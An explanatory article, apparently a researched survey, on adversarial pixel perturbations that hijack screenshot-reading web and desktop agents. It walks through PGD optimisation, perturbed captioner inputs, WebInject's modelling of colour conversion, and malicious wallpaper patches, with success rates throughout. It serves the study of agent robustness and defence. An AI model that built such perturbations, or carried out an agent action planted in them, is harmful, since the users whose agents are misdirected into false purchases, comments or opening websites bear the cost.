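# Adversarial pixel perturbations against web agents that read screenshots

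## How agents see web pages and what a pixel perturbation is

A web agent is a program that carries out tasks on websites for a user, such as searching a shop, filling in a form, posting a comment or placing an order. A language model chooses its actions. In many current agents this is a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text and picks what to click partly from a screenshot. Strangers supply much of what a screenshot shows, such as sellers' product photos and the pictures in forum posts. Since 2024 researchers have shown that a stranger who controls one such picture can change its pixels by amounts people rarely notice, so that the agent clicks, buys or reports what the stranger wants. The attack depends on how the agent passes a page to its model and on a mathematical property of the model.

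### The loop of a web agent

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 910 tasks on self-hosted classifieds, shopping and forum sites, models the agent and the website as a step-by-step decision process. At each step, the site is in some state, such as a particular page or shopping cart. The agent observes only part of that state, its model outputs an action, and the site moves to a new state. The loop runs until the agent issues a stop command, which includes an answer if the user asked a question.

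*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides each step an agent takes into four stages. The agent's software first builds the observation, typically a screenshot plus a list of the elements the agent can act on next, each with a label such as a number. It then sends the observation and the user's request to the model, which returns free text, such as some reasoning followed by a recommendation to click element 21. Next, ordinary code extracts the command, often with a text-matching pattern, and discards the reasoning. Finally, the software looks up which page element has the label 21 and makes the browser click it.

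Only a few characters of the model's reply reach the browser, so an attacker who wants a particular click needs to control only those characters. Koh and colleagues had agents name a label instead of screen coordinates because many models at the time had not been trained to point to exact locations.

### Observation modes

*WebArena* (2023), the benchmark on which VisualWebArena builds, could already present a page in three ways: as page code (HTML), as an accessibility tree, or as a screenshot, which to a computer is an array of colour values. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows an old Wikipedia home page in all three. In the code, the link to the home page sits inside tags and attributes. In the tree, it is one short line containing a number, the word "link" and the link's name. In the screenshot, it is only coloured pixels in the shape of letters.

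Koh and colleagues added the labelled screenshot, in which a script draws a numbered box around every element the agent can act on. They also used the open model BLIP-2 to caption every image on the page and inserted the captions into the accessibility tree as alt-text, the field web authors use to describe pictures to blind visitors.

| Observation mode | What the agent's model receives | Where image pixels go |
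|---|---|---|
| Page code | HTML as text | Nowhere |
| Accessibility tree | A text list of links, buttons and headings | Nowhere |
| Accessibility tree with captions | The same list plus machine-written image descriptions | To the captioner |
| Screenshot | The rendered page as an image | To the agent's model |
| Labelled screenshot | The rendered page with numbered boxes | To the agent's model |
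| Screenshot with accessibility tree | An image and a text list | To the agent's model |

With a captioned tree, the model that chooses the action receives only text, but some of that text depends on pixels that a stranger uploaded. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) used this dependence to attack an agent through its captioner in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*. Such an agent is therefore not text-only in the strict sense, which covers agents whose model receives only text from the page's code or accessibility tree.

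Developers accept the exposure because screenshots help agents complete tasks. For example, a shopper may ask for a green polo shirt when the listing never mentions the colour. On VisualWebArena, GPT-4 completed 7.25% of tasks from the accessibility tree alone and 12.75% when image captions were added. GPT-4V, which can also read images, completed 15.05% with a screenshot, captions and the tree, and 16.37% with a labelled screenshot and captions. People completed 88.7%. The models date from early 2024, and Koh and colleagues wrote the tasks to require vision, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a current agent gains from a screenshot on ordinary errands. Later papers still combine screenshots with text. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) uses a screenshot with an accessibility tree as its main observation, and *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) gives its web agents page code, a screenshot and the tree.

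### From pixels to an output

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. A vision encoder cuts this grid into square patches. The widely used encoder CLIP ViT-L/14 cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder turns each patch into an embedding (a long list of numbers) and combines information across patches in many layers. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the design that open vision-language models of the time shared, in which a projection model converts the image embeddings into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The language model processes the image and word vectors together, then outputs a score for every possible next token (a word or part of one).

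Every operation on this path is arithmetic with a well-defined slope, so the chain rule can give the slope of the score for the token "21" with respect to each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224-pixel square image. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks, computes all these slopes in one backward pass. An attacker uses them to adjust the image while keeping the model's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights. Some image-processing software between the page and the model does not allow slopes to be computed through it, so Han and colleagues rewrote the resizing and patch-cutting steps in a form that does.

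Attackers can't follow a gradient in small steps through text, because they can replace one token with another but can't change a token by one part in 255. Carlini and colleagues measured how hard this makes optimising text, using test cases on GPT-2, a small text model, for which brute force had already found a working input. The better of two text optimisers solved 11.1% of cases when it could use as many tokens as the known input, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many.

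### The objective, the budget and PGD

Call the original image x, the change to it δ, the rest of the model's input q (the user's request and the page text) and the output the attacker wants y. The targeted objective is

maximise log p(y | x + δ, q), subject to −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for every colour value i.

Here p is the probability the model assigns to y. If y is several tokens long, the attacker adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens, each conditional on the ones before it. The perturbation budget ε is an L-infinity bound, which caps how much each colour value can change but lets the attacker change every value in the photo at once.

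Projected gradient descent solves this approximately, by repeating one update:

new x = clip(old x + α × sign of the slope of log p at old x).

The sign is +1 or −1, α is the step size, and "clip" returns any value that has left the budget to its edge.

If a colour value is 120 and the budget is 16/255, the attacker can change it to anything from 104 to 136. With a step of 2, the attacker computes the slope, finds that a higher value makes y more probable, and sets the value to 122. The other values change in the same step, so the attacker then computes the slope again. If it stays positive, the value reaches 136 after eight steps. A ninth step would raise it to 138, so the attacker clips it back to 136. If the slope instead turns negative at the fifth step, the value falls from 128 to 126. A value that starts at 250 can rise only to 255, the maximum for a colour value.

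The fast gradient sign method, which came before PGD, takes a single step of full size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that many small clipped steps work better than one large one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They tested small classifiers of digits and thumbnail photos, so the conjecture is less certain for vision-language models, but PGD is still the usual tool for attacking those models too.

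An attacker also does not know what the user will ask. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) therefore optimised one image on a training set of 52,000 instructions, then tested it on instructions outside that set.

### Attacks that resemble pixel perturbations

Other attacks exploit the same untrusted content without using gradients. An attacker can put instructions inside an image in text that people can also read. They can also place misleading buttons in pop-ups and advertisements, or hide text in the page code where human visitors don't see it. Han and colleagues describe an attack that adds persuasively worded page elements near a legitimate form field, so that the agent types the user's private data into the wrong box. All of these attacks work only if the model follows an instruction or a cue.

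Hidden text affects an agent that reads the page code but not one that sees only screenshots. Readable words inside a picture can reach a screenshot agent or a captioner, but not an agent that receives only the accessibility tree. A pixel perturbation can reach the same agents as words inside a picture, but a moderator who opens the file sees an ordinary product photo. Wu and colleagues argue that image attacks deserve more attention because they are harder to detect and the uploader can plausibly deny them.

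The distinction between pixel perturbations and meaningful visible content is less clear in a patch attack, where the attacker can change a small region of the image without any limit on how much each pixel changes. When Bailey and colleagues optimised patches to work at any position in the image, the patches came to contain recognisable text and objects.

### Types of access and the attack success rate

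In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's weights and can compute exact gradients. This is realistic for agents that run open models, and for closed agents that use an open captioner. If the weights are secret, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the victim, or use a query-based attack, which sends trial images to the victim and adjusts them according to its replies. Mądry and colleagues put transfer and queries in one class because neither gives the attacker the victim's gradients. Transfer requires no contact with the victim beforehand, whereas queries cost money and leave a record. Estimating one gradient by changing one colour value at a time would take about 150,000 queries for a 224-by-224-pixel image, though better methods need fewer.

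Studies also differ in how much of the page the attacker can alter. Wu and colleagues give the attacker the rights of an ordinary seller, who can alter one image covering less than 5% of the page's pixels. Han and colleagues also limit the attacker to one image once the agent is running, but allow white-box access to the agent's code and model while the attacker prepares that image. Other work lets the attacker alter the whole rendered page, which is more realistic for a malicious site owner than for a seller.

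The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Each study chooses its own goal and cases, so a 50% rate in one study can correspond to a much lower or higher rate under another's definition. When an attack tries to force a model to output a particular sentence, Bailey and colleagues count it as successful only if the reply matches that sentence exactly. Wu and colleagues check whether the website's final state or the agent's answer meets the attacker's goal. They use only tasks where an agent succeeded without an attack, and they start the agent on the page that holds the trigger. Han and colleagues count browser clicks on the attacker's item, and keep only tasks where the agent chose something else without the attack.

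### From image classifiers to web agents

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make an image classifier output a label they chose. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the period, labelled their altered photos "ostrich", though the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where 1 is the full range of a colour value. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, random noise more than twice as strong as their perturbations caused errors at most 22.7% of the time. Adversarial examples made for one network also caused errors in others, at rates from 2% to 87.1% depending on the pair. Defences have improved slowly. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on PGD examples and kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos.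 Bailey and colleagues note that the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 rose only from 65.88% in October 2020 to 70.69% in August 2023.

By then researchers were attacking models that write text. In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues made several open vision-language models produce toxic phrases in every case they tried, starting from images of random noise and with no effective limit on pixel changes. Bailey and colleagues limited how much each pixel could change, a constraint that matters for an uploaded photo. They forced the open model LLaVA to produce an exact sentence in 94% of test cases at a budget of 4/255 and 99% at 8/255, but never at 2/255. A text attack with 32 freely chosen tokens succeeded in 13.5% of cases, partly because its outputs often added stray words after the sentence. Bailey and colleagues were concerned about future assistants that browse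 the web for their users, and with screenshot-analysing assistants in mind they also tested patches. Their images had a 0% success rate on a model they weren't optimised on, even when they were optimised on two other models together. In 2024 Wu and colleagues applied the method to working web agents with VisualWebArena-Adv, a set of 200 tasks that gives an attacker a goal on Koh and colleagues' sites.

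## Attacks on the captioner that describes page images to the agent

### The 200 tasks of VisualWebArena-Adv

Wu and colleagues built each task from a VisualWebArena task that the best agent in Koh and colleagues' paper could complete. From the pages the agent had visited, they picked a random image to be the trigger image, the only image the attacker controls. They then wrote a goal for the attacker and hand-coded a function that checks whether a run met it.

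The goals come from 25 templates. Fifteen are for what Wu and colleagues call illusioning, in which the agent keeps working on the user's request but with false information about an item, such as its colour, its price, a car's mileage or the seller's email address. The other ten are for goal misdirection, in which the agent does something the user never asked for, such as adding an item to the cart, upvoting a post, or leaving a positive comment when the user wanted a negative one.

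At the end of a run, the checking function returns 0 or 1 depending on, for example, whether the target product is in the cart or the browser is on the target page. When the agent has to write free text into a form, GPT-4 judges whether the text is close enough. The attacker's success criteria always differ from the user's, so an agent can't meet them just by completing the user's task.

The attacker, an ordinary user of the classifieds, forum or shopping site, can't touch other people's listings, the site's design, the user's request or the agent's prompts. The perturbation of the trigger image, which covers less than 5% of the page, has a budget of 16/256, practically the same as 16/255. (In a second setting the attacker adds a piece of text to the listing instead.)

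Every run starts on the page that holds the trigger, so the attack success rate (ASR) covers only agents that have already reached the attacker's listing. If only one agent in ten opened that page, an ASR of 31% would mean that the attacker hijacked about 3% of all agents.

Later work has reused the benchmark for other attacks. *AgentTypo* (2025) uses it to test a method that places readable words inside images and needs no access to a model's gradients.

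### From a product photo to a false caption

Each agent in this experiment used a closed model (GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3 Opus) to choose actions and an open model, LLaVA, to caption images. Wu and colleagues point out that components like the captioner often run on the client side rather than on the main model provider's servers.

The attacker chooses a text z for the captioner to output instead of an accurate description. They then download the captioner and use its gradients to perturb the image so that z becomes as probable an output as the perturbation budget allows.

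Attacking the captioner is simpler than attacking the agent's main model. The captioner only describes an image, so the attacker can optimize the perturbation without guessing the user's request or the rest of the page.

The attacker uploads the result as a normal product photo. When an agent opens the page, its software passes the photo to the captioner, which outputs z. The software then inserts z into the text that describes the page, where the photo's description belongs. The closed model receives this text, the user's request and the screenshot, and chooses an action.

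A captioner normally writes a short phrase describing a picture, but Wu and colleagues made one produce text unlike a normal caption, including several sentences of instructions to the agent. The caption contained the attacker's text in 92% of cases. Some of the target texts were false descriptions, some added a false claim about an item's price or ranking, and some told the agent to pursue another goal without reasoning step by step. In one example, GPT-4V reasons correctly and clicks the right product when there is no attack, but with the perturbed photo on the page it clicks the wrong product and writes out no reasoning.

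The attacker's goal was met in 31% of cases with GPT-4o as the main model and in 67% with GPT-4V. The rates differ a great deal by type of goal:

| Agent's main model (all with a captioner) | Illusioning ASR | Goal misdirection ASR | User's task completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 75% | 57% | 82% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 45% | 61% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 11% | 74% |

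GPT-4o stood out because captions rarely changed its goal. Wu and colleagues suggest that this could come from the instruction hierarchy, a training method that teaches a model to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. GPT-4o was much less resistant to illusioning, which still worked about half the time. This makes sense because a false price is not an instruction, and a model that has learned to ignore commands in page text still has to read prices there.

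The same image often still works when the user asks for something else. Wu and colleagues reran successful attacks from the same page with a different request, and the attacks succeeded again in 87% of cases with GPT-4V, 82% with Claude 3 Opus, and 67% with both Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The captioner's output doesn't depend on the request, so the failures presumably come from the main model, which decides what to do with the caption.

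These models are old. The versions with dates in their names are from February to May 2024, and attack success rates may be quite different for 2026 models, some of which have had much more training against injected instructions. The 92% figure doesn't depend on the main model, but it would change if developers used a captioner that is harder to perturb.

### Why the attack needs no transfer

An attack on the captioner doesn't depend on transfer, as attacks on closed models usually do, because the perturbation only has to fool the open captioner. The closed model receives the caption as ordinary text, which every language model can read.

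To check whether the perturbed images also fooled the closed model, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4V to caption them. It described the images accurately in 95% of cases and never produced the attacker's text. When the closed model wrote its own captions in place of the captioner's, the attack success rate for illusioning fell to 5% or 6% for all four models.

In the successful attacks, the closed model could interpret the screenshot correctly but acted on a caption that contradicted it. Wu and colleagues conclude that these models rely heavily on text when text and image disagree. Their second attack, computed on open CLIP image encoders, instead targets the closed model's own vision and needs to transfer to that model.

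The captioner attack is in effect a text injection that enters through an image. The malicious text is never on the website, because the captioner writes it inside the agent's software after the page has loaded. If the website's operator used a filter to scan listings for suspicious instructions, it would find a normal description and a normal-looking photo.

Developers could drop the captioner, but on these tasks GPT-4V completed 82% of users' requests with captions and 60% without them. Having the main model write the captions recovers most of that loss, bringing GPT-4V to 77%, but it takes many calls to an expensive model, since 70% of the pages in the evaluation had more than ten images.

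### Measuring how far the attack travels inside an agent

Agents have been gaining components, and a single ASR for the whole system doesn't show which one let the attack through. Wu and colleagues therefore draw the agent as a graph whose nodes are the environment and the agent's components, such as the captioner and the policy model (the model that chooses actions). Each arrow runs from one node to another that takes its output as input.

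Each arrow gets a weight between 0 and 1, which measures how much adversarial influence passes along it. To find it, take one output c that travels along the arrow and ask how often the attacker could succeed, at most, if nothing further downstream were attacked. Wu and colleagues call this AdvIn(c). On a website that responds the same way every time, it is either 0 or 1. A caption scores 1 if a policy model that followed it perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal, and an action scores 1 if it leads to that goal. The weight of the arrow e is the average over the outputs that the upstream components produce:

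λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)], with c drawn from the outputs on e.

Suppose that 80% of captions carry the attacker's text and that the policy model follows such a caption half the time. The arrow from the captioner to the policy model has a weight of 0.8, because a policy model that always followed such captions would meet the attacker's goal in 80% of runs. The arrow leaving the policy model has a weight of 0.4, because only 40% of runs contain actions that lead to that goal. Because the policy model halves the weight, it counts as making the agent more robust.

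For the GPT-4o agent, the same calculation starts at 1 because the attacker controls the trigger image. The value falls to 0.92 after the captioner and to 0.31 after GPT-4o, the policy model, so the captioner stopped very little and GPT-4o stopped about two thirds of what reached it.

An arrow's weight depends only on what is upstream of it, so a developer who adds a component at the end of the chain can keep the earlier weights and measure only the new ones. The method counts an arrow as 0 in any run that doesn't use it. If a checking component accepts the agent's first attempt 40% of the time, a second attempt happens in only 60% of runs, so no arrow leading into that second attempt can weigh more than 0.6.

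The weights reflect the worst case for the components downstream but not for the attacker, because Wu and colleagues measured them with particular attacks. They describe these as well-engineered versions of existing attacks that give only a lower bound on the risk. A stronger attack could raise every number in the chain. A weight can also be low because a component does its task poorly. Gemini 1.5 Pro completed only 62% of the users' own requests, so some of its resistance to goal misdirection may just be failure to complete the attacker's task.

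### Evaluators and tree search

Wu and colleagues used the graph to study two popular ways of making agents more capable. Both use more computation on each task and add a component that evaluates the policy model's work.

The first is the reflexion agent. After the policy model finishes an attempt, an evaluator reads the whole record and decides whether the user's goal was achieved. If not, the evaluator writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the policy model tries again with this advice. The second is tree search, in which the policy model proposes several actions and the search algorithm picks among them using a value function, which scores how promising each action looks.

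| Agent (GPT-4o, captioner attack) | ASR with the added component clean | ASR with the added component also attacked |
|---|---|---|
| With an evaluator | 25% | 36% |
| With a value function | 26% | 38% |

The agent without either component had an ASR of 31%. A clean evaluator helps because it rejects some hijacked attempts and its reflections steer the next attempt back towards the user's request. If the attacker also compromises the evaluator, the evaluator can approve a hijacked attempt, or reject a good one and write a reflection that pushes the policy model towards the attacker's goal. The second attempt, meant to correct mistakes, then gives the attacker another chance.

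When Wu and colleagues attacked only the added value function, the attack success rate (ASR) was just 8%. A low rate is expected because a value function can only choose among the actions that the policy model proposes, and few of those serve the attacker if the policy model is working from uncorrupted captions.

Wu and colleagues summarise the increases in ASR as 15% for the evaluator and 20% for the value function. These are relative increases, equal to five and seven percentage points. If each rate covers all 200 tasks, five points is ten tasks, and the standard error of a single rate near 31% is about three points. The comparisons are more reliable than that error suggests because they use the same tasks throughout. The exact sizes are still uncertain, so the direction is the more useful finding. An increase is also plausible because a component that judges an agent's work has to look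 at what the agent saw, some of which came from the attacker.

A developer would have to create the conditions in the clean column deliberately, for instance by giving the evaluator only information from parts of the page that strangers can't edit. An evaluator that reads the same captions as the policy model also receives the false caption.

### Do agents in 2026 still use separate captioners?

Some web agents use a separate model to describe images. Hwang, Zhang and Padwal (2026) built one from small open models in *WebChallenger*. GLM-4-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, makes the decisions, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision model, describes the images. On VisualWebArena, they used an even smaller captioner, Qwen3-VL-4B, and the agent completed 48.7% of tasks, about three times the rate of Koh and colleagues' best agent in 2024. Anyone can download both captioners, so an attacker would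 have the white-box access that the captioner attack requires.

More steps separate the caption from the agent's action in this system than in the agents that Wu and colleagues attacked. The agent first selects the sections of the page that look relevant. For each section, the language model extracts the details that matter for the task, with the image descriptions in its prompt. It then condenses the extracts into a one-paragraph summary before choosing an action. The agent graph therefore has two more places where adversarial influence could drop.

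A summary of task-relevant facts might not help equally against both kinds of attack goal. It could well leave out a stray command but keep a false price, because a shopper's agent needs the price. The summary also goes into the agent's history, so any false detail in it could affect later steps on other pages. These are predictions from the design, and the attack success rates from 2024 can't be applied to it.

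Hwang and colleagues also ran the agent with GPT-5 in place of GLM-4-32B, which raised its score on a 165-task subset of WebArena from 58.8% to 68.7%. If that run kept the open captioner, the agent had the same structure as the agents of 2024, in which a closed model read an open model's descriptions of images supplied by strangers.

Other agents have dropped the captioner. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a general-purpose agent that receives the accessibility tree and a labelled screenshot, so the image pixels go straight to the main model. Against such an agent, an attacker needs the main model's weights or a perturbation that transfers to that model. Two research systems are too few to show how common separate captioners are in commercial products, but they show that developers haven't settled on one design. Developers have a reason to use a small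 captioner because it costs less, but they need one less as main models get better at reading screenshots.

Some web agents now also receive audio as text. Kerboua and colleagues test agents on tasks that include audio and video. One of the agents' tools runs a local copy of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and merges the transcript into the accessibility tree. A recording that a stranger uploaded thus becomes page text through a model whose weights anyone can download, just as a product photo does through a captioner. On the 79 audio and video tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.0% when it could request transcripts and video frames, and 26.6% when it could not.

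## Carrying a perturbation through rendering, colour conversion and resizing

The agent's software gives the captioner each photo as a separate image, so an attack on the captioner doesn't have to survive being displayed and captured in a screenshot. When the agent's main model reads a screenshot, the browser has already scaled the photo to fit the page, the computer may have converted its colours for the monitor, and the agent's software has resized the screenshot to fit the model. Each step changes pixel values, so a perturbation that works on the attacker's copy of an image may no longer work when it reaches the model.

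Two attacks from 2025 handle rendering, colour conversion and resizing in different ways. The attacker controls the whole page in WebInject and one picture on the screen in the malicious image patch attack.

### What happens to a pixel between the page and the model

The browser first calculates how many pixels wide an image will be by multiplying its width in the page layout, given in abstract units, by a device scale factor, the number of screen pixels per unit. Browser Use, a toolkit for building web agents, lets developers set both this factor and the size of the page area, and its documentation suggests a factor of 2.0 or 3.0 for high-resolution screenshots. A photo 450 units wide covers 450 pixels at a factor of 1 and 900 at a factor of 2, so the browser has to merge pixels or interpolate new ones to fit the photo to the screenshot.

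The next step is colour conversion. The same colour values can look different on two monitors, so each monitor has an ICC profile, a standard file describing how it reproduces colour. Software uses the profile to convert a page's colour values into ones that will look right on that monitor, and a screenshot can record the converted values. One developer with a custom profile displayed a pure green image (0, 255, 0) in Chrome, took a screenshot, and found (34, 255, 42). The blue value rose by 42, more than twice a perturbation budget of 16/255.

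Last, the agent resizes the screenshot. If it halves the width and height by simple averaging, each 2×2 block of pixels becomes one pixel. Changes of +16, −16, +16 and −16 within a block then cancel out, while raising all four pixels by 16 raises the resulting pixel by 16. An attacker who computes gradients through the resizing step gets the second kind of perturbation automatically, because the gradient is the same for all four pixels.

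### Why a perturbation computed on a screenshot can fail

Let I be the page's pixel values before colour conversion and M the conversion, so that M(I) is the screenshot. An attacker can add a perturbation δ to the page but can't edit the agent's screenshot, so the model receives M(I + δ). Running PGD directly on a screenshot instead finds a δ that makes the model choose the wrong action on M(I) + δ, which is generally a different image.

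Suppose that, near some colour, the conversion passes on 80% of any change in red and 90% of any change in green, and leaks 10% of each into the other. If PGD computes a perturbation of +16 in red and −16 in green, the screenshot changes by about +11 and −13. The signs are preserved, but the sizes are wrong by amounts that vary across the page because the conversion is nonlinear. If the attacker's monitor also differs from the victim's, the colours underneath the perturbation shift too.

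Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025), in *WebInject*, tested how much this matters by computing perturbations on screenshots and then adding them to the pages. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0% for all five models on all ten collections of pages.

The attack counted as successful only if the model output exactly the chosen action, normally a click at one randomly chosen coordinate. A model that got one digit of the coordinate wrong scored the same as one unaffected by the perturbation. The zero success rate therefore shows that the uncorrected perturbation lost its precise control, but not how much influence it still had.

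### WebInject: control of the whole page

Wang and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who can also change the page's source code. The attacker picks an action a and looks for one perturbation that works for many requests, monitors and histories. In the notation used earlier, the objective is

maximise Σ_q Σ_d Σ_h log p(a | r(N_d(I_d + δ)), q, h),

subject to −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for every colour value, and δᵢ = 0 outside a region that all the target monitors share.

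Here q is a user's request, d is a monitor, and I_d is the page as the browser draws it for that monitor. N_d is a neural network that imitates the monitor's colour conversion, and r resizes the result for the model in a way that lets gradients through. The variable h is the agent's history, the list of earlier actions that its software includes in the prompt.

The attacker doesn't know what the agent did before it reached the page, so for each page Wang and colleagues generated ten random histories, each a sequence of three to five of the agent's possible actions. They tested on a separate set of random sequences. Each of the 2,500 optimisation steps uses a random batch of requests and histories, then clips the perturbation to the budget and sets it to zero outside the shared region.

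The network N_d is needed because the real conversion gives no usable gradients. Wang and colleagues trained one network per monitor on 16,240 pairs, each made up of a page's pixel values and the matching screenshot. Once trained, the network is ordinary differentiable arithmetic, so backpropagation can run from the model's output through the resizing and the imitated conversion to the page. This adds little cost. On one graphics card, it took 1.7 to 2.6 minutes longer per page and monitor than optimising on the screenshot directly. (An attacker who knew a profile's formula could perhaps write out a differentiable version by hand, but a trained network works for any profile.)

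Monitors show different amounts of a page. One page rendered at 3,200 by 1,556 pixels on a 24-inch iMac and 3,840 by 1,916 on a 27-inch LG monitor. A perturbation meant for both can cover only the region the two images share, about two thirds of the LG image.

Finally, the attacker adds code that applies the perturbation to the page's pixels after the browser has drawn them. Links and buttons still work for human visitors.

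### How well WebInject works

The test pages came from five categories: blogs, shops, education, healthcare and personal portfolios. Wang and colleagues saved 212 real pages and had GPT-4-Turbo generate another 500. GPT-4-Turbo also wrote ten plausible requests for each page. The five victim models were small and open, with roughly 4 to 11 billion parameters. One of them, UI-TARS, was trained specifically to operate graphical interfaces. The perturbation budget was 16/255.

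The main comparison was with pop-ups that contained an eye-catching line, an instruction and a misleading banner at the target coordinate. Wang and colleagues tried four wordings of the instruction.

| Agent's model | ASR of the best pop-up | ASR of a perturbation computed on the screenshot | ASR of WebInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 14.7% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 9.5% | 0% | 96.3% |
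| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 34.5% | 0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.0% | 0% | 97.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.2% | 0% | 97.2% |

The lead over the best pop-up was largest on Gemma-3, at 91 percentage points, and smallest on Llama-3.2, at about 63 points. The pop-ups had the easier test, since a click anywhere on the banner counted. They also needed no access to the model's weights, so the attackers being compared had very different resources.

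Real pages were slightly harder to attack than generated ones. WebInject's attack success rate ranged from 93% to 98% across the real collections and from 98% to nearly 100% across the generated ones.

Wang and colleagues also varied the conditions:

- Raising the budget from 4/255 to 32/255 brought the average ASR to nearly 100%. They note that earlier work generally treats budgets up to 16/255 as hard to see.
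- Targeting up to five monitors at once (three physical and two simulated) lowered the ASR only slightly, although the shared region shrank.
- On generated blog pages with Phi-4, nine other target actions, including typing text, pressing a keyboard shortcut and ending the task, succeeded in 97.6% to 99.3% of cases.
- When GPT-4-Turbo reworded the users' requests, the ASR stayed between 87% and 96%.

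The headline figures use the same ten requests that the attacker optimised for, and the reworded requests still ask for the same things.

 

No test covered a user whose goal the attacker had not foreseen. Each test covered one decision on one page rather than a whole task.

An attacker who controls a page's code can already make any button on it do whatever they like, so steering a click from one part of the page to another gains them little. The other target actions (typing, keyboard shortcuts and ending the task) matter more, because they affect what the agent does in ways the page's code can't.

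Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers usually can't edit the source code of highly trusted sites such as Amazon. They didn't test whether the perturbations transfer to closed models, because good transfer usually requires optimising on several surrogate models and they lacked the computing power.

### Malicious image patches: control of one picture

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, assume an attacker with much less control. They target operating-system agents, which use a whole computer and not just a browser. The attacker's image appears on screen as part of a desktop wallpaper or in a social media post. The perturbed patch is 1,000 by 1,000 pixels in the wallpaper and 900 by 900 in the post, about 14% and 12% of a screenshot of 3,239 by 2,159 pixels.

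The budget is 25/255, larger than WebInject's. In the wallpaper, the perturbation fades towards the corners of the patch, and the average limit falls to about 3/255.

The agents come from Windows Agent Arena, a test environment with 154 tasks on a Windows computer. A screen parser first adds numbered boxes to the screenshot and lists the boxed elements with their positions. The model then receives the annotated screenshot, the list, the user's request and notes on earlier steps, and replies with a short program that the agent runs.

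Gradients can't pass through the parser, and the perturbation might change which boxes the parser draws. Aichberger and colleagues handle both problems by choosing a patch area with no boxes in it, running the parser once, and optimising on the annotated screenshot. They check at intervals that the parser still draws no boxes in the patch, and would return to an earlier version if it did. They never had to in their experiments, probably because the changes were so small.

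The attack also replaces resizing with a differentiable approximation and rounds the perturbation to whole numbers after every optimisation step, since an image file can't store a colour value of 120.4. Optimisation stops when the model assigns more than 99% probability to every token of the attacker's program.

Each patch encodes the whole program, so the agent doesn't have to work out how to achieve the attacker's goal. One program (33 tokens) fills the computer's memory, and the other (52 tokens) opens an explicit website. An attack counts as successful only if the model's output matches the program exactly.

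### Results on new requests, screens and parsers

A patch optimised for one request and one screenshot worked every time on that pair. It also worked on 57% to 100% of 12 new requests when the model always chose its most probable token. It never worked on new screenshots.

Aichberger and colleagues then optimised each patch on all combinations of 12 requests and 12 screenshots, which took 20,000 steps for the wallpaper and 28,000 for the post. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the ASR at temperature 0, where the model always chooses its most probable token. The figure in brackets is the ASR at temperature 1, where the model samples tokens according to their probabilities.

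| Test conditions | Wallpaper, memory program | Wallpaper, website program | Post, memory program | Post, website program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and screens used in optimisation | 100% (93%) | 100% (93%) | 100% (90%) | 100% (92%) |
| New requests and new screens | 100% (89%) | 100% (90%) | 100% (75%) | 100% (84%) |
| New requests, new screens and a different parser | 59% (36%) | 40% (24%) | 62% (29%) | 98% (71%) |

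The new requests were a harder test than WebInject's rewordings because they were different tasks, such as exporting a document or setting a timer. The new screens were an easier test, since icons moved around the desktop but never covered the patch, and the attacker's post always came first in the feed. How well an adversarial image works when the page around it changes more than this is a separate problem.

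Changing the parser changes both the boxes and the text list, neither of which the attacker controls. The attack often still worked, but its success rate ranged from 40% to 98% at temperature 0, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the patch and setting.

Another test measured whether a patch works when the agent encounters it partway through a task. The user asked for a summary of the latest posts on a social media site, and the agent took one to ten steps to get there from an empty desktop. At temperature 0, the memory program succeeded in 100% of cases on screens from the optimisation set and 67% on new ones. The website program succeeded in 61% and 42%, respectively. The patches generally fail more often when the agent has a history the attacker didn't plan for, but the attack remains useful.

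### Patches on a model they weren't optimised for

Aichberger and colleagues optimised one wallpaper patch on three Llama 3.2 Vision models at the same time: the 11-billion-parameter model with and without instruction tuning, and the instruction-tuned 90-billion-parameter model. The optimisation took about 74,000 steps. The patch succeeded in at least 91% of cases on all three models, even at temperature 1.

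The attack had a 0% success rate at every temperature on the fourth model in the family, the 90-billion-parameter version without instruction tuning, although it made the attacker's program slightly more probable. This model is about as closely related to the other three as one could find, so the result is a bad sign for transfer to unrelated models.

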